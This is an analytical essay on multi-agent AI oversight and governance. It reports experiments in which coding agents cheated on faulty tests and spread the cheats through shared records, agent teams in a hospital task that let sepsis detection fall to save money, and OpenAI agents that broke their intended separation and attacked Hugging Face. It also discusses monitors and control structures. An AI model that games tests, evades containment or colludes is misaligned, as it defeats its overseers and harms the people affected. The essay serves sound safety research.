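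Pairing a model with a weak unrelated model can be worse than pairing it with a strong related one. Suppose the best available model misses 5% of faults. If it is paired with a related model that also misses 5%, and the correlation between their misses is 0.36, 2.0% of faults get past both. If it is paired with an unrelated model that misses 20%, and the correlation is 0.26, 3.3% get past both.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) found more benefit in a small experiment with 150 errors planted in programs and documents. Two reviews by fresh sessions of the model that had apparently written the material caught 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by another developer's model raised this to 56.7%. However, two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from a better reviewer rather than from variety.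 A lightweight outside model was no better than the original one.

Taking a vote among unreliable models doesn't solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, including about nine in ten of those the majority got wrong.

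Some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses, but the result favours Drexler's use of critics over a vote. A lone critic who can point to the relevant paragraph of the law should win against 14 others. Without evidence they can check, people cannot tell that critic from one who is mistaken.

Gorbett and colleagues also show how to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. An engineer could ask two checkers separately about "The filter will last a year" and "The filter will fail within a year". If both checkers accept both statements, they share at least one error. This method exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' answers, depending on the dataset, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes. It misses shared errors when both checkers confidently reject the true statement and accept the false one.

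### How cheating spread through a team

Errors can also pass from one agent to another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade tricks to pass the test and told agents to stop and report any problem they could not solve. Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone.

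Vaid then put agents in teams of four or 16 that could read one another's earlier code, along with a label showing whether the automatic tests had accepted it. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Some of this gap could exist because some problems are easier to cheat on. But in a later experiment Vaid controlled what the agents saw, and seeing a single accepted cheat still raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%.

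The starting cheating rate of 44% was largely due to a sentence telling agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When Vaid removed the sentence and showed agents an empty record, about 6% cheated.

Catching a cheat did not stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the rejected code cheated anyway. The rejected code still showed them a method that passed the test. Warnings worked better if they came early. A warning from an honest teammate brought cheating down to 20% when the record did not say whether a cheat had been accepted, but 82% of agents ignored the same warning after the tests had accepted the cheat.

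In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The share of agents that cheated grew from 11% to 30% in three rounds where honest agents stayed silent, but was 12% at the end where they posted warnings.

The agents copied something that worked and did not need to conspire, so rewarding them for exposing a plot would not have helped much, but limiting what they could read might have. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem 70% of the time when they continued in the same conversation. Fresh agents that took over with only written notes cheated 39% of the time, close to the 32% for agents with no such history. This supports Drexler's preference for models that start each task without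 memory of the last one.

The choice of model mattered at least as much as the structure. Most of the experiments used one small OpenAI model, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where Vaid showed it an accepted cheat. Vaid also mentions a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so no developer's models can be relied on to avoid copying cheats.

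### Harm that was nobody's job

A team can also do worse than its members because each one leaves a problem to the others. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either one agent did all the work, or a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents, all running on the same model.

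The instructions contained two goals that could not both be met. The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and sending a patient home cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people. Treating only those 27 would bring the average to (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500)/100 = $1,445, so the agents had to choose between catching enough sepsis cases and staying within the cost limit.

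Teams chose money more often than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 points or less with two weaker ones. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A model's behaviour on its own or in one team is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour in another team.

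Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, less likely to notice that it was missing sick patients, and less likely to fix the problem if they did notice. In a statistical analysis, these three differences accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task but much less on the news task. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term psychologists use when bystanders each expect someone else to help.

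Most of the remedies they tried did not work reliably:

| Change to the team | Effect on the safety gap |
|---|---|
| Programmers, the manager or special reviewers check each part | Unreliable, even when told to consider the safety of the whole |
| A group chat | Some improvement on the sepsis task with two models |
| A written statement of the safety requirements | Modest and uneven improvement |
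| One programmer responsible for the safety of the whole, with power to change any file | Large improvement with most models on the sepsis task |
| The written statement and the safety lead together | Closed the gap on the sepsis task, and nearly closed it on the news task with four of five models |

The reviews failed, which suggests that adding checkers won't necessarily make a system safe. Most of the remedies also left the agents to decide how many deaths are acceptable to save money. People at the hospital should make that kind of decision, and a good framework would have sent the conflicting goals back to them.

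### Agents that broke their separation

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a security test with agents that it meant to keep apart. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faults in the test made many agents' tasks impossible, so these agents shared the aim of getting a passing score by other means.

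Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. A calculation that treats every agent as purely selfish would not predict this. The incident also shows that designers can't assume communication between agents is limited just because they intended it to be. They have to test the barriers and plan for their failure.

Even the investigation had trouble staying independent. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the three investigators had so much material to read that they relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the attack. Cotra said they did not believe that agent had deceived them but could not confirm this. She also said that relying only on stronger barriers is a "losing battle" while agents keep their motive to cheat.

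### Whether anyone meets Drexler's conditions

These results do not refute Drexler, because his conditions were mostly absent:

| | What Drexler recommends | Vaid | Srinivasan and colleagues | OpenAI's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Varied training | One model in most experiments | One model per team | Several models from one developer |
| Aims | Opposed | The same kind of task | One shared goal | A passing score from the same scorer |
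| Communication | Few, narrow channels | A shared record of code | A shared set of files | None intended, but agents created it |

But ordinary deployments look more like these experiments than like his design, because the specialisation that Genewein and colleagues found among agents is often superficial. Even in Bun's port to Rust, which limited what the reviewers could see, copies of Claude both wrote and reviewed the code. Bun's existing tests, at least, did not depend on Claude's judgement.

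Using varied models costs more, and the benefit depends on how much a missed fault would cost. Suppose one piece of work in 100 at the vaccine plant has a fault that costs $5,000 if nobody catches it, and each checker misses 10% of faults. With one checker, the average loss is $5 per piece of work. Given the correlations Gorbett and colleagues measured, a second checker from the same model family cuts this to $2.12, and one from a different family cuts it to $1.67. Using a different family therefore saves an extra 45 cents per piece, which may not justify dealing with a second supplier. If the fault costs $5 million, it saves an extra $450 per piece. Reuse doesn't make the checks cheaper, because the plant has to pay for each one.

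Limited communication can keep a system from conspiring, but a system that knows nothing about the whole can't protect it. Drexler suggests that developers often leave out general knowledge that a system doesn't need for its task, which makes it harder for the system to find others to collude with. But the programmers in the sepsis teams failed partly because each attended only to a part.

One solution is to keep the builders apart and let a single monitor see everything. The safety lead in the sepsis experiment could see everything but could also change any file, so a dishonest or mistaken lead could have done great damage. The vaccine plant could let its monitor stop the work and call the project director, but not change anything. Nobody has shown that a monitor with only these powers would work as well. It would also help if the monitor came from a different developer than the builders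 and received their results but no messages from them.

Drexler's claim therefore seems partly right. Structure can make deliberate collusion much harder, and the experiments somewhat support limiting memory and communication. But structure helps much less with mistakes that all good models share. Drexler also states in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that no component is critical, which is too strong for the teams Srinivasan and colleagues studied. In those teams, one agent with responsibility for the whole made most of the difference.

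### Audit, rotation and separated duties

Human institutions have long used similar defences against fraud. In a well-run company, one person orders steel tanks, another confirms that they have arrived and a third pays the bill, so all three would have to collude to get a false invoice paid. If each had an independent 5% chance of joining a fraud, all three would join one time in 8,000. Companies also move staff between posts, because a newcomer may find what a predecessor hid. They also bring in outside auditors who don't depend on the people they examine.

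These methods work less well with copies of one model. Three copies in the three posts may respond to a temptation in the same way, which would make the chance of fraud one in 20. Replacing one copy with another brings no new judgement, but it does remove the old copy's memory, and Vaid's experiment with fresh agents suggests that this helps. An auditor that runs on the same model as the staff has little independence from them.

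Models from different companies also make more similar errors than different people do, at least in some work. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If three forecasters are equally accurate, the average of their forecasts is as accurate as the average of 3/(1 + 2ρ) independent forecasts, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. That comes to 1.2 for the three models and 2.1 for three people with a correlation of 0.2.

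Copies do have some advantages for an auditor. A company can put a model through 3,000 staged frauds before giving it the job, which it can't do with an employee, and it learns something about every copy from the result. Such tests are less convincing if the model can tell that they are staged, so the company would need to mix some into real work. It can also keep a record of every message and start each copy without any memory of the others.

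The most independent checker is often a physical device or a fixed limit rather than an AI model. The vaccine plant could guard against forged temperature records by putting a sealed thermometer in the cold store that sends its readings straight to the regulator. Its bank could refuse any payment above the limit for steel tanks. No argument from an agent would change the reading or the limit. But these safeguards cover only what people thought to measure or cap, so the plant would still need monitors and auditors for everything else.

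## Whether law and public bodies can keep AI a tool

Where firms compete, each gains by removing people from the work before its rivals do, so people who want AI to remain a tool need a law that binds every firm or an agreement among the firms. Agreement looks difficult. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that calls for a coordinated slowdown split the industry in September, as worries grew that AI was evading human control. Most of the job therefore falls to governments, and researchers disagree about whether governments need to forbid anything.

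### A ban on one combination

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, traces the danger of AI to the combination of autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at mental work). AlphaGo is highly intelligent at Go but can do nothing else, while a chatbot that waits for instructions is general but has little autonomy. A system that matched or exceeded the best people in all three could replace people entirely, and Aguirre argues that nobody could control something they can neither understand nor predict. He wants the law to bar that combination but allow powerful tools, including larger systems that people build out of tools and oversee.

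Some of the dangers he lists could arise even if AI systems always obey. For example, a few companies could use them to absorb much of the economy, or one country could attack another to stop it from getting such systems first.

Drexler would let a very capable general model fill many bounded roles, and would rely on the roles and checks for safety. Aguirre would also limit how powerful the model could be. This makes sense because a short program can turn a predictor into an agent, so a company that sells a general and highly intelligent model can't be sure that its customers won't make it autonomous.

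Aguirre's test for which AI systems to forbid has become harder to apply since March 2025, when he could still write that autonomy lagged behind. The agents that moved Bun to Rust ran on a general model and needed little direction, though a person still chose the project. A legislature that adopted the test now would have to decide whether such agents, which are already widely used, are autonomous enough to forbid.

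### Limits on computation and rules on liability

Autonomy and intelligence are hard to measure, so Aguirre would start with computation, which is easier to count. Companies would report how much they use to train and run each model, and governments would cap both. The training cap is meant to keep models from becoming too powerful, and the operating cap to keep them from working too fast. Both are necessary because a company could otherwise train a model just below the training limit and then run a million copies together. Only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, and they could build the limits into the hardware, much as phone makers build in security features.

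A fixed cap on computation would weaken as methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, then after five years a company could stay within the cap and build a model that would have needed 32 times the cap when it was set. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap, and would eventually have to police computers that are much more ordinary. A cap therefore seems more useful for delaying such models than for preventing them permanently.

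Aguirre also proposes strict liability for developers of systems that combine all three properties. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its system causes even if nobody can show that the developer was careless. A safe harbour would exempt more limited and controllable systems from this rule.

Suppose an agent would earn its developer $20 million a year more than a tool, but would cause other people an average of $30 million in harm a year. If victims can prove carelessness for only a fifth of the harm, the developer pays $6 million and still gains $14 million by choosing the agent. Under strict liability, it pays the full $30 million and loses $10 million by choosing the agent, so it would do better to sell the tool.

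This works poorly for disasters. If the same average harm came from a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a $30 billion catastrophe, a developer worth $5 billion could lose at most that amount. Its expected payment would be only $5 million a year, and the agent would be profitable again. Aguirre's plan allows for this by requiring developers of the most dangerous systems to give extensive safety guarantees before they build or release them.

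### Control through ordinary institutions

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also want AI to remain a tool that people control, but they think this doesn't require a ban. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly, but over decades and through existing institutions. Better methods can appear quickly, but companies must then turn them into products, and customers must reorganise their work around them. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because customers and regulators there demand evidence first.

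Narayanan and Kapoor also think control includes more than approving each action or giving a machine the right values. Engineers already control dangerous equipment with restricted access, monitoring and automatic cut-offs, and the two expect a growing share of human work to be controlling AI in these ways. They think a system's abilities matter less than the power people give it.

Narayanan and Kapoor differ most sharply from Aguirre over models that could be misused. Aguirre would restrict who can build the strongest ones. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, making society better at absorbing attacks and accidents, for instance by repairing software faults before criminals find them. They fear that restriction would concentrate power in a few companies and leave everyone else unprepared if one of those companies failed. Aguirre would have to reply that resilience is no use against a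 system that people can't control at all. The choice between restriction and resilience therefore depends largely on whether such a system is possible and how soon it could be built.

Their argument about slow adoption fits the vaccine plant, where a regulator can refuse a permit. It fits AI companies much less well, because no outside body has to approve their use of AI to write code and speed up work on new models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's codebase in September and was speeding up work on the next model.

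Resilience has more support. In a statement of research priorities that more than 100 contributors helped write, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) made resilience one of their four main areas because efforts to prevent harm had left gaps. But they also note that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. Ordinary institutions can supply those incentives only if they have rules to enforce.

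### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. It classes a system as high-risk if it affects the safety of certain regulated products, or if it does one of a list of sensitive jobs, such as helping to choose whom to hire. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to:

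- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system in a safe state

This is an attempt to require effective control as well as a formal right to approve. But it doesn't set how many errors the people must catch, and it lets the measures vary with the risk. A regulator could use the test suggested for the vaccine plant's board, introducing faults deliberately to see who notices them.

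Article 14 mostly lets AI act as an agent, provided that someone can watch it and stop it. One clause is stricter for systems that identify people from a distance, for example by face. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. This makes the system a tool by law, because its answer has no effect until people accept it. But governments can waive this rule by law for police, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, and those are some of the areas where a false match could do the most harm.

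None of this applies yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed jobs and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that the second date is a year later than lawmakers first planned. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, lawmakers postponed the rules partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes only give the EU more time.

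The Act does forbid some uses of AI outright, regardless of how autonomous the system is. Since 2 December 2026, its bans have covered systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or images of child sexual abuse.

### What American rules require

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on government access to new AI models. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that companies may give security agencies early access to the models best at cyberattack and defence, but that the agencies cannot approve or block a release.

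In practice, the government has also restricted access to AI models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes what amounts to a licensing system. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that by July officials were deciding which companies could use the newest models, although a White House official said the government did not approve releases.

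People outside the government cannot easily tell what the rules are. In October the government still had not published its framework, and Conner could not say which models it covered. Allen (2026) announced in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that his organisation, Protect Democracy, was suing for information about the framework. Heath (2026) objects in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the order relies on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking. Secret rules may stop a dangerous release, but they give control to a few officials, and voters cannot revise them without seeing them.

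AI companies' leaders also signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House on 29 September. Görgen (2026) writes in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the commitment recommends internal controls and leaves audits to the companies' own boards. No public authority receives the reports or can punish a company that breaks the commitment.

A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in Congress in September would go much further. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. The magazine *Reason* objected in November that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. Aguirre's proposal has a similar difficulty, since any definition strict enough to stop a dangerous system early may also catch systems already on sale.

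| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Does it limit what AI may do? |
|---|---|---|
| EU duty of human oversight | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Mostly no, but people must be able to watch, override and stop it |
| EU bans on particular uses | In force | Yes, whether the system is a tool or an agent |
| US access before release | Officially voluntary, and unpublished | No, but officials have delayed models and restricted who may use them |
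| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Proposed | Yes, by forbidding people to build certain systems |

### Why institutions listen to people

A law can require that a person be able to shut an AI system down, but that person may work for an institution that no longer responds to what most people want. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that people could lose control in this way without any machine rebelling. Economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they depend on people to work, buy, create, vote and fight. As AI takes over these roles, that dependence weakens. The losses also reinforce one another. For example, a company that no longer needs workers might use its wealth to lobby for looser rules and fund media that present automation as natural, making further automation easier. The paper warns that people's loss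 of influence could become effectively irreversible.

Suppose a government raises 80% of its tax revenue from people's work and 20% from automated companies. A general strike would cost it most of its revenue, so it would have to negotiate. If the shares were reversed, the same strike would cost it 20%, and it might prefer to wait until the strikers gave up.

*Liberty by Design* points out that soldiers and staff can refuse a leader's orders. This is one example of a wider power people have today, since any institution fails if enough of its people leave. In a fully automated institution, the leaders alone may hold power. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) explores a similar outcome, in which AI as capable as people concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. He presents this as an unlikely extreme and says AI could also bring abundance and unprecedented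 freedom.

One reply is that many people already have influence without working. Pensioners do little paid work, but governments are careful not to offend them because they vote. This reply is good as long as elections work, but elections depend on people who count votes honestly, judges who are willing to rule against the government and soldiers who refuse to keep a defeated leader in office. If AI filled all those jobs and answered to the leader, voting would give people much less influence. That seems a strong reason for the law to reserve some public jobs for people even when AI could do them better.

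Another reply is that institutions won't become fully automated. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that even artificial general intelligence would not necessarily lead to a truly post-human bureaucracy. They may be right, but people's leverage could shrink long before full automation. A leader who needs only 100 officials instead of 10,000 could choose them for their loyalty, and would no longer have to tolerate some who will refuse an illegal order.

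*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions whether civilisation is still organised around human flourishing, and suggests that the decline may have begun long before AI. This is a fair warning against comparing an automated future with an idealised present. It isn't very reassuring, though, because institutions that already neglect people could neglect them more.

*Liberty by Design* argues that new laws are necessary but insufficient, since a government with very capable AI could outpace the bodies meant to restrain it. It therefore recommends that legislatures and courts use AI to expand their own oversight, with people still in charge. For instance, a court could have AI read every order that a ministry issues, where its clerks could once have read only a sample. The court would need systems that did not come from the ministry, or a shared flaw could cause both to miss the same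 problems. It would also have to understand what its systems found. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 20 years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore."

### The dispute of November 2026

Leaders of AI companies have begun to argue in public about whether people should hand over such decisions. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said at Harvard in October that the industry had a "silent consensus" that machines would come to run companies and governments. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes his explanation: "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable." Ball rejected this consensus and later published the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (2026),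 speaking for himself and not for OpenAI. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an AI developer who held such a view. He did not want people to live under a benevolent AI, but the only other future he could see after superintelligence was one in which everyone died.

On 25 November the debate turned to Anthropic. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some of the company's employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had said in February that people would want AI to take over in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", but would want to stay in charge in many others, even if they made worse decisions. Supporters of handing over safety-critical decisions cite driverless cars and argue that once a machine is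 clearly safer, refusing to use it is irrational or even unethical.

Rival executives disagreed, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." According to Castro, Altman also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes his view that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He opposes letting AI govern but often supports letting it do a whole job, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He accused his rivals of repeating slogans such as "AI should be just a tool" "without actually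 doing anything different in their products". *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei about the slogans.

Amodei's distinction is sensible, and close to Drexler's between carrying out a bounded task and choosing its ends. But some jobs involve governing. The agents that wrote the sepsis program had an ordinary programming task, and they ended up deciding how many patients to leave untreated to save money. A company that takes the distinction seriously has to specify which choices within a job belong to people, and build its agents to stop when they reach one.

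He also has a point about the slogans, since his rivals sell agents too. These executives all have commercial reasons to sound careful, so their products are better evidence than their speeches. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, is similarly sceptical of Amodei. He argues that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found Amodei's denial consistent with his earlier public statements.

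Mowshowitz mainly complains that none of the companies has a workable plan for keeping people in charge of superintelligent AI. He thinks every alternative to a handover is at least as bad, except not building such systems. Boaz Barak, who now also argues for human control, hopes that AI monitors can keep badly behaved systems in check. Mowshowitz points out that even Barak's plan needs a limit on how fast AI improves, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set one. Aguirre's caps on computation could provide such a limit, but one country's caps would not bind developers elsewhere, so governments would have to solve the same competition problem the companies face.
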